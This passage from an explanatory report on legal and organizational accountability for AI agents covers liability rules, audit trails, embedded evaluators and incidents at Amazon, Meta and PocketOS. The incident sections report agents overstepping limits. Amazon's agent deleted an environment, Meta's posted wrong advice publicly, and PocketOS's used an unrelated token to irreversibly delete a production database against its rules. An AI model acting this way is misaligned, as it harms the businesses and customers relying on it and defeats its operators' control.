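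These words would give the lender's reviewer a decent argument. With 96 seconds per proposal, the reviewer may have had the competence and the authority but not the support, which the lender has a duty to provide. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's summary, puts the maximum fine for deployers that break such rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine falls on the deployer, and the Act doesn't make the assigned overseer cover the deployer's losses. But companies now have to assign an overseer, and the Act doesn't stop them from blaming that person internally.

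The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Nobody will know how many proposals a day are too many until courts and regulators apply Article 26.

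### Data protection law already applies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is in force now and covers the lender because the agent uses customers' personal data. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *The accountability principle* explains that the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, must comply with the regulation and be able to prove it. A lender that can't show how it checked the agent's proposals therefore breaches this principle, even if most of the proposals were correct.

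The ICO applies the same idea to agents under UK law. It says that agents are not legal entities and that organizations remain responsible even if they try to blame the agent. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* notes that the ICO's report, from January 2026, isn't formal guidance. Its conclusion is hardly surprising, though, because the GDPR has never treated software as a party that can be held responsible.

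A harder question is whether a regulator must find a guilty employee before it can fine the company. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, answered it in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). Berlin's data protection authority had fined Deutsche Wohnen, a property company with about 163,000 homes, more than €14 million for keeping tenants' data that it should have erased. A Berlin court threw out the fine because it read German law as requiring an offense by an individual in the company's leadership.

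The Court of Justice rejected the requirement that regulators attribute an infringement to an identified person before fining a company, reasoning that it would risk weakening the deterrent effect of fines. The court held that a company is liable for infringements by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf.

This largely solves the problem of many hands for fines, because the regulator doesn't have to choose between the clerk, the engineer and the reviewer. But the infringement must still be intentional or negligent, as Pingen (2024) explains in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines*. Software has neither state of mind, so a regulator would have to look for negligence in how the company chose, tested and supervised the agent. The GDPR also requires regulators to consider a company's technical and organizational measures when they set the amount, which gives the lender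 a financial reason to have good controls before anything goes wrong.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case over a few hundred dollars decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated elsewhere on its website, didn't allow claims after travel.

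Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The customer, Moffatt, won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

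The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, which is ordinary negligence. It did not hold the airline liable merely because the chatbot was wrong, and it did not name, or need to name, a careless employee. Barry Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step beyond earlier decisions on software that follows a fixed program.

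It would be a mistake to rely too much on this case. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada defended itself badly, giving the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. A company that could produce test results and a record of corrections might persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care, and the customer could then lose even though the chatbot had misled them.

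A later American case concerns whether a software vendor can be liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software sold by Workday and was rejected every time. He sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, because they had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to its software. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

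If the theory holds, a deployer and a vendor could both be liable for the same decision. Neither case involved software that moves money or changes accounts on its own, but it would be odd to hold a company responsible for what its chatbot told a customer and not for its agent freezing her account.

Suing the vendor for a defective product under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive wouldn't help the customer recover a late fee. The directive covers injury, damage to personal property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. Jenkins and colleagues note that it treats software as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove fault. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

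### Directors, officers and senior managers

So far the bill has gone to the company. Several legal systems also reach the people who run it, on very different terms.

| Rule | Who may be liable | What the other side has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's duty of oversight | Directors and officers | Bad faith, such as having no reporting system or knowingly ignoring warnings |
| US responsible corporate officer doctrine | Executives with authority over the violation | That they could have prevented or corrected it and didn't |
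| UK Senior Managers Regime | The named manager for that part of a financial firm | That the firm broke a rule there and the manager didn't take reasonable steps |
| German duty to supervise | The owner of the business | An intentional or negligent failure of supervision that made the breach easier |

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts set the standard for their directors. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious legal problems to their attention. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. In a 2023 case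 about McDonald's, a Delaware judge confirmed that officers owe a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility.

The standard is easy to meet. A lender's board that gets a quarterly report on complaints about the agent and asks questions about it is almost certainly safe from liability, even if the report is mediocre. Courts have also been reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risk, so directors would have little to fear from the manufacturer's 200 surplus bearings. Directors owe the duty to the company, so any damages normally go to the company, and the customer with the frozen account gets nothing.

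The responsible corporate officer doctrine is much harsher, and requires even less knowledge than command responsibility does. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, because rodents had got into food at a warehouse in Baltimore, even though he had delegated sanitation to others. Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to, not that he intended it or took part in it. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to do either. However, the penalty was a $50 fine on each of five counts, and courts have mostly confined the doctrine to public welfare laws such as those on food, drugs and pollution. An executive might be liable under it for an agent that controls the temperature in a vaccine warehouse, but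 not for one that pays invoices.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and later spread to most financial firms. It assigns each senior function to a named person. A regulator must approve that person, and a written statement lists their responsibilities. In banks and the largest other firms, every part of the business must have a senior manager responsible for it, so any agent a lender uses is some senior manager's responsibility.

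In April 2018, for example, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system built by a sister company, and many of its 5.2 million customers couldn't use their accounts properly. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. Although the sister company had built the system, the following year they also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised its supplier adequately. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's assurance that its agent is ready would be in much the same position.

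German law, as the Court of Justice quotes it, comes closest to stating the idea of institutional oversight in one sentence. A business owner commits an offense by failing to supervise, if proper supervision would have prevented a breach or made it harder. Supervision includes choosing the supervisors carefully and monitoring them. But such a failure is hard to prove. The Berlin court that referred the Deutsche Wohnen case said that producing evidence of one was extremely complex and often impossible.

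### Should the firm pay, or the person in charge?

The case for making the firm liable is strong. The firm has the money to cover losses, it benefits from the agent, and the customer can find it. No manager could have covered a loss like Knight Capital's $460 million. A customer shouldn't have to work out whether the engineer or the reviewer was at fault to get a late fee refunded.

A fine on the firm may have little effect on the person who made the decision. Suppose a lender's head of loan servicing saves it $60,000 a year by not hiring a second reviewer, and the chance of a fine in any year is 5%. The fine would have to exceed $1.2 million for the lender to lose money on average. A manager who owns 0.01% of the shares would bear $120 of a $1.2 million fine, an expected cost of $6 a year, while a bonus worth 2% of the saving would be $1,200. The other shareholders, who knew nothing about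 the second reviewer, would pay nearly all of the fine, and the manager may have moved to another company before it is imposed.

A personal penalty would change that calculation, perhaps too much. Suppose an agent would save the lender $500,000 a year after allowing for its mistakes. The manager responsible for it would get $1,000 of that as a bonus and face a 1% chance each year of a $200,000 penalty, an expected cost of $2,000. A sensible manager would turn the agent down, and the lender and its customers would lose the benefits. Managers might also keep the agent but add approvals to protect themselves, leaving another tired reviewer to click through another 300 proposals.

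The other danger is that a company required to name a responsible person can choose a scapegoat with an impressive title and no power to stop the agent. This only moves the moral crumple zone higher in the company. The Court of Justice was right not to make a company's own liability depend on identifying a guilty individual, because the company would then have an interest in making sure that nobody could be identified.

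The firm and the officer should both be liable, but for different things. The firm should compensate the customer, and regulators should be able to fine it without identifying anyone. The officer, like the payments manager, should be penalized only for failing at duties that the company listed in advance and gave them the power to carry out. That is roughly what happened at TSB, where the bank's fine was about 600 times Abarca's. An officer who carried out those duties would have a defense even if the agent then harmed somebody, which should remove much of the reason for excessive caution.

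The officer also has to bear the penalty personally. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff. Outside finance, a company can often get a similar effect by holding back part of a manager's bonus for a few years. It can then cancel the $1,200 awarded for doing without a second reviewer when the complaints come in.

It is hard to tell how well the British version works. Regulators have fined very few individuals under it, which could mean that managers have become more careful or that cases are difficult to prove. The British version also depends on regulators who approve managers and inspect firms, and the manufacturer, like most companies outside finance, has no such regulator. The manufacturer's board could still adopt the written statement for its finance director and ask each year whether the director has the staff and authority to do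 what it says.

The reviewer should be liable to the lender only for something close to recklessness, such as approving proposals without opening them when there was time to read them. A stricter standard would punish reviewers for a workload that somebody else chose, and give them a reason to hide their mistakes.

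## Records, audits and outside examiners

A lender can tell a reckless reviewer from an overloaded one only if it recorded what the reviewer saw and how long each decision took. Other controls depend on records too. A finance director can set a $10,000 limit on an agent's payments but won't know whether it works until somebody compares it with what the agent has paid.

### What an audit trail has to record

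An audit trail is a protected record from which someone can reconstruct an agent's actions and the authority for each. For the payment that included 200 unwanted bearings, the entries might look like this:

| What the trail records | Entry for the bearings |
|---|---|
| Agent instance | Payments agent, copy 3, with the versions of its model and settings |
| Authority | The payments manager's grant of up to $10,000 per payment, valid until June 30 |
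| Action | Matched 200 surplus bearings to an older order and scheduled the transfer |
| Approval | None, because the invoice passed version 7 of the matching rule |
| Result | The bank sent the money on March 12, and the factory later reported that it didn't need the bearings |

The audit trail has to include the model's version number as well as the agent's name. The vendor may have updated the model since March, and without the version number an auditor can't tell whether today's agent would make the same mistake. The trail also has to show what authority had been granted at the time of payment, because managers change limits. If a clerk approved the payment, the trail should include what was on the clerk's screen.

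The payment result should come from the bank, since an agent can report a payment that never went through. For the same reason, the payment software should write the audit trail, and neither the agent nor its managers should be able to edit it.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that very detailed logs can expose private data and let employers watch their staff, without helping anyone get a mistake corrected. They would keep one record per action and show each reader only the relevant part. For example, a customer needs to know what happened to their account and who can fix it, but doesn't need the agent's error messages.

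### A complete log and a frozen account

The lender whose agent froze the account of a woman who had made every payment could have a perfect audit trail. It would identify the agent, the grant, the proposal, the reviewer who clicked "approve" and the minute the freeze took effect. But suppose the staff who answer her call can't see the trail, and only the head of loan servicing, who is away until Monday, can lift a freeze. Her rent payment bounces on Friday because nobody on duty could stop or correct the error, even though the lender can explain exactly how it happened.

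Shi and DiFranzo argue that seven things have to stay connected for each important action. The first three are permission, the action itself and a trace, their word for the log. The others are a checkpoint where someone can still stop the action, validation by an independent checker, recovery, and contestation, which lets the affected person have the action reviewed. The lender has the first three. Its checkpoint is a reviewer who has 96 seconds and probably relies on the agent's own summary, so the validation isn't very independent. The customer may not know that an agent was involved.

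The repairs are mostly organizational. The lender could send each affected customer a reference number, let a duty manager lift freezes the same day, and refund the late fee. But lifting the freeze won't undo the bounced rent payment. Shi and DiFranzo recommend stronger checks before actions that are hard to recover from, so the lender could also notify customers a day before freezing their accounts, unless it suspects fraud.

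### What the public can find out

Shi and DiFranzo also examined how much public documents reveal about these controls. They collected 63 documents on agents, of which 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They started with works they already knew, then searched academic databases, official documentation and engineering notes. Each document had to describe a system that does more than generate text, describe at least one mechanism through which the system acts, and give enough detail to judge at least two controls. One person then rated how clearly each document described each control.

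| What a reader might look for | Clear | Partial | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent uses | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Where a checkpoint comes | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Whether the validator is independent | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| How to recover from an error | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| How to contest a result | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Many ratings were "partial" because the documents often mentioned human review or rollback without specifying when the review happens or what the rollback can undo. The only clear account of how to contest a result came from general work on AI design, not from a document about a working agent.

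Shi and DiFranzo make clear that the study measures what is publicly visible and can't show which controls companies have or whether those controls work. A company may have an excellent complaints process that it has never described in public. Shi and DiFranzo also deliberately chose detailed documents, so the sample isn't representative, and they didn't have a second person check the ratings.

Some of the gap probably comes from the method. The sample included only documents that describe how the agent acts, which favors a high score for tools. Naming the tools was enough for a "clear" rating, while a general statement that a person reviews the work counted only as "partial". Someone writing about a coding benchmark also has little reason to discuss complaints. But the 17 sources that weren't research papers followed the same pattern. Eleven were clear about tools, one was clear about checkpoints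 and none was clear about recovery.

The manufacturer therefore shouldn't expect to choose a payments agent by reading about it. It will have to ask the vendor how to stop or recover a payment, which is another reason to negotiate audit rights before buying.

### How many payments an auditor has to check

Once the manufacturer has an audit trail, its internal auditors (the third line in the three lines model) can check a sample of payments against it. They need a larger sample to find rarer errors.

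Suppose that a fraction p of payments contains an error and the auditor picks n payments at random. Each payment is free of the error with probability 1 − p, so all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If the error occurs in 0.1% of payments, p is 0.001 and n is 2,994.2, so the auditor has to check 2,995 payments. That is about five days of the payments agent's work. Checking them at three minutes each would take one auditor about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. For small values of p, 3 divided by p is a good approximation of n.

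A more typical sample of 100 payments a month has only a 9.5% chance of including such an error in any one month, and a 70% chance over a year. An agent that makes 150,000 payments a year makes about 150 of these errors.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. An auditor who recognizes 60% of them needs to check about 5,000 payments. The sample also has to cover the whole year. If a software update in October caused the error, an auditor who draws all 2,995 payments from one week in March will miss it.

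A clean sample is easy to misread. If the auditor checks 2,995 payments and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 0.1%, but that could still mean more than 100 errors a year. That many duplicate payments for printer paper may be acceptable, but 100 payments of $9,000 each to a fraudster would cost $900,000.

Random sampling is impractical for rarer errors. Suppose three of the year's 150,000 payments are disastrous. If the auditor checks a fraction f of all payments, the chance of missing all three is about (1 − f)³. To bring that chance down to 5%, the auditor has to check about 63% of the payments, or roughly 95,000.

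The auditor needs far fewer checks when looking where errors are likely. Suppose that 5% of payments go to recently registered suppliers and that these payments contain 80% of the errors. The error rate in that group is then 1.6%, compared with 0.1% overall, and the auditor needs to check only 186 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The auditor should still take a small random sample of the other payments, because the guess about new suppliers may be wrong.

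Software can also compare every payment with its order, delivery record and grant of authority, so finding errors that someone can describe in advance doesn't depend on sampling. Planted false invoices can test whether the controls catch errors too rare to turn up in a sample. But an audit usually finds a disastrous error after the money has gone, so the manufacturer should use limits to prevent the worst errors and audits to check that the limits work.

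### Learning from a known failure

In an incident review, the reviewer starts with a known failure and works out which control should have stopped it. When the factory complains about the 200 bearings, the reviewer can look up the payment and see that the matching rule allowed an old order. The reviewer can then search the whole trail for other payments matched to orders more than 90 days old. If there are 40 of them, the complaint has led the reviewer to a problem that a monthly sample of 100 would probably have missed, since 40 payments in 150,000 is less than 0.03%.

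The review should end with a change and a test of it. For example, once the software has a 90-day limit on matching, the payments manager could submit a false invoice to check that the limit works. Errors caught by luck are also worth reviewing, because the next one may get through.

The records have to last long enough for this. If the manufacturer deletes its logs after 90 days and a supplier mentions a double payment ten months later, the reviewer will have very little evidence. Shi and DiFranzo cite research which found that investigators need system documentation and information about the agent's tools as well as activity logs, and the vendor may hold much of this. When two companies' agents are involved, the manufacturer's records cover only its own side of the exchange.

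Reviews are also biased because they start from complaints, and people don't report every error. A supplier the agent hasn't paid will call within days, but one it has paid twice may keep quiet. The manufacturer therefore needs to review random samples as well, even though they are inefficient.

### Assessors inside AI companies

The manufacturer can audit its own payments but not the way an AI developer trains and monitors the model behind them. Outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. It cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the problem arose much earlier in development.

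In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team has company equipment and office space. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

The Anthropic terms below come from 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). The OpenAI terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

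| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged material and usually model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
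| Publication | Anthropic can't veto it | Two reports, with nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | One report, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Categories set in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls within them | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

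All three teams may tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. METR has the strongest terms of the three. It also has a narrower agreement with OpenAI to examine one large training run. Goodfire studies the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the company's own researchers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when Apollo's team is contacted by an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to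 other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

These complaints are fair, because staff who aren't on an approved list may be the ones who know what is going wrong. But even limited access is better than testing a finished model from outside.

### What the assessors have found

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an outsider can learn from private documents. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. That figure is technically below 2, but the two versions would give a reader very different impressions.

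METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's redactions limited how much readers could check in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing but still have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

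This assessment isn't a clean test of the terms Anthropic announced in October, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, not just information in narrow categories. A review's terms are also a poor guide to what a company will do. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions. That review was quite critical and, according to 春夏冬, attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards.

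### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its assessors to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison works well for access, because banks and AI companies both know more about their own risks than any outsider does. Someone independent therefore has to work inside them to catch problems early.

Outside examiners of AI companies have less power than bank examiners. Examiners of American national banks can by law inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove an executive, and the bank can't dismiss the examiners. METR, Apollo and Transluce can publish criticism and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests.

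The companies also have much more control over whether the work continues. The OpenAI pilots with Apollo and Transluce expire after a few months unless OpenAI agrees to more, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. METR's team works at Anthropic under an enforceable contract, but Anthropic entered it voluntarily and could decline to sign another. Before the October announcement, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. SE Gyges also questioned METR's independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

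METR may be a meaningful check, although SE Gyges concludes that it can't be. Ending the arrangement after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, and fear of embarrassment restrains companies to some extent, though probably least when they have something serious to hide. In one respect, the assessors have more freedom than bank examiners, whose findings are mostly confidential by law. Legal powers also don't guarantee good supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, who hadn't made it fix the problems in time.

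A dispute in Britain shows why the missing powers matter. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, saying the redacted information was commercially sensitive, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

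Byrne has the better argument. The danger of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a public body that agrees to secrecy. Banks routinely give their examiners commercial secrets on those terms. Anthropic could reasonably ask how a parliamentary committee would protect the material, but a bank would give its regulator such material on the first request.

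A company's board can give an examiner some of the power that these assessors lack. Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can bring access disputes to the same committee. The manufacturer could go further with the outside accountant who tests its payments agent. The board's audit committee, rather than the finance director, would hire the accountant, and only the committee could end the contract. The accountant would see every record and report directly to the committee, which could order the agent switched off.

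## What early company deployments show

The manufacturer is hypothetical, which is partly why its controls look good. Amazon, Meta and PocketOS, a small software company, have had real accidents with agents, and the public accounts of those accidents sometimes conflict.

### Amazon's Cost Explorer

In December 2025, some customers of Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), could not use Cost Explorer, which shows them their spending. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. According to Reuters's summary, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software ran.

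According to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. By default, Kiro asks for authorization before every action, so somebody either approved the change or had switched the prompts off. Amazon hasn't explained which. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

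The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon calls the claim that another event affected AWS "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, Amazon had also said the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service, so the denial may be narrower than it sounds.

Despite their difference in tone, both accounts of the December incident say that an engineer had more access than the job required and that an agent used it. The missing control was therefore least privilege. Amazon called the involvement of AI a coincidence, because the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. Excess access does make the same damage possible without AI, but an agent that picks its own steps is more likely than an engineer to try deleting a whole environment to fix a small problem.

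Afterwards, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't define a "peer" or say whether the rule covers access by agents. If the rule requires a second engineer's approval before anyone gets into a live system, it is a sensible separation of duties. The second engineer has one narrow question to answer, like the technician who could have checked Knight Capital's eighth server.

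### A senior engineer's signature

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week. During one, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the outages. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, and the later one left this out.

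Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice from an AI tool, which had based it on an outdated internal wiki. Amazon acknowledged that its systems lacked a control to keep one team's mistake from having "broader impact than it should have".

Accounts differ on what changed afterwards. The Financial Times article, reposted as *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, cites a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers needed more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements and mentions only an update to its internal guidance. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the meeting Treadwell had called was a regular weekly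 review.

The denial is hard to reconcile with the briefing note, unless Amazon dropped the plan or considered it a restatement of existing practice. The rule therefore can't safely be cited as one Amazon adopted. Accounts agree more about a separate measure. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes a temporary program that adds what internal documents call "controlled friction" to software changes for about 335 of the most important retail systems.

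The sign-off rule is a good test case for what counts as institutional oversight, whether or not Amazon adopted it. The rule is partly institutional because the company decides which changes need approval and engineers can't approve their own, but stopping a bad change still depends entirely on one person reading it.

Suppose a senior engineer must approve every AI-assisted change made by eight colleagues, each of whom makes five a day. Reviewing all 40 at ten minutes each would take six hours and 40 minutes. The engineer would either stop doing any other work or start approving changes without reading them. If only the two changes a day that touched payments or checkout needed approval, review would take 20 minutes.

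A second reader can help. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* notes that Amazon already had ordinary code review, so the senior engineer's approval would be an additional check. If each reader misses 40% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 16% of faults. If their misses correlate at 0.5, the formula for two checkers gives 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28%. Both figures are better than 40%, though both readers could be relying on the same outdated wiki.

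The rule might not have caught the one incident that Amazon links to AI. The engineer took advice from an AI tool but, according to Amazon, used no AI-written code. Labeling the change "AI-assisted" would have depended on the engineer mentioning the tool. A limit on how far any faulty change can spread would have worked no matter who made the mistake.

The sign-off rule therefore mostly adds one more individual reviewer, although the organization decides where to put that reviewer. The program for the 335 systems is closer to institutional oversight because it concentrates effort where a fault would do the most harm. Both measures also need people, and Amazon had laid off about 30,000 corporate employees in the preceding October and January. Those cuts could have contributed to the outages. If so, asking the remaining senior staff to approve more changes would be a poor remedy.

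### Wrong advice at Meta

Also in March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a second employee had an agent analyze it. The agent was supposed to show its answer only to the second employee, but it posted the answer on the forum. The answer was wrong, and The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that an employee then followed it, which gave other staff access to company and user data that they weren't authorized to see.

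The exposure lasted almost two hours according to The Verge, and more than two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Company spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent only answered a question. Clayton added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks.

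The employee's mistake exposed sensitive data to colleagues for about two hours. Clayton is probably right that a more careful employee would have prevented this. But that explanation also blames the nearest person, as in Elish's moral crumple zones, and a label that reads "this is a bot" is a very weak control.

At least one organizational control was missing, since the agent could post without anyone's approval. Meta hasn't published the technical details, but it probably also lacked an effective second check on changes to who can see sensitive data. That check matters more than approval of the post, because if the employee who consulted the agent had seen the answer first, they might have tested it, or they might have believed it and posted it themselves.

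Narrower permissions for the agent wouldn't have been enough, because the harmful change used the employee's permissions. Nik Kairinos of RAIDS AI, an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access, only "a human to trust its output". A company that locks down its agents therefore still has to limit what one person can do on an agent's advice.

ITPro reports that the incident led to a security review. Meta hasn't announced what it changed as a result, so the case is little help in judging remedies.

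### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to run reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent doing a routine task in staging, a version of the system meant for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a login credential that didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

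To delete the Railway volume, the agent needed an API token, a digital key that lets one program give commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single command. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database, which was stored on the volume.

Crane was at his computer during the incident. He told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he watched it happen and then began getting texts because systems were going down. The agent hadn't asked him anything, so he had no request to refuse.

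Written rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions that nobody had requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This "confession" attracted a lot of attention, but it isn't good evidence of the cause, because a language model composes such an explanation after the fact. Crane drew the useful lesson that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing".

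PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for everything in the company's Railway account. Crane blames Railway for not warning of this and for not offering tokens limited to particular operations or environments. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

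Crane and Abdelwahab may both have a point. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are each limited to a workspace, project or environment. A token limited to staging would have protected the database. But if PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its live service, a token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete the volume there. Crane wanted a token that could only change domains, and the only option on Abdelwahab's list with such fine-grained permissions is a login system for outside applications.

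Railway also allowed no time to undo a volume deletion sent by a program through its API, while someone who gave the same command on its website had 48 hours. Programs therefore had less protection than people, even though they were less likely to catch a mistake. The deletion also made the volume's ordinary backups unavailable, and the newest other backup that Crane could find was three months old.

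Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Railway had separate off-site copies, however, and Abdelwahab reports that it later recovered all the data, which many retellings leave out. The disruption was serious and lasted more than a day, but the permanent loss Crane feared when he wrote his post did not happen.

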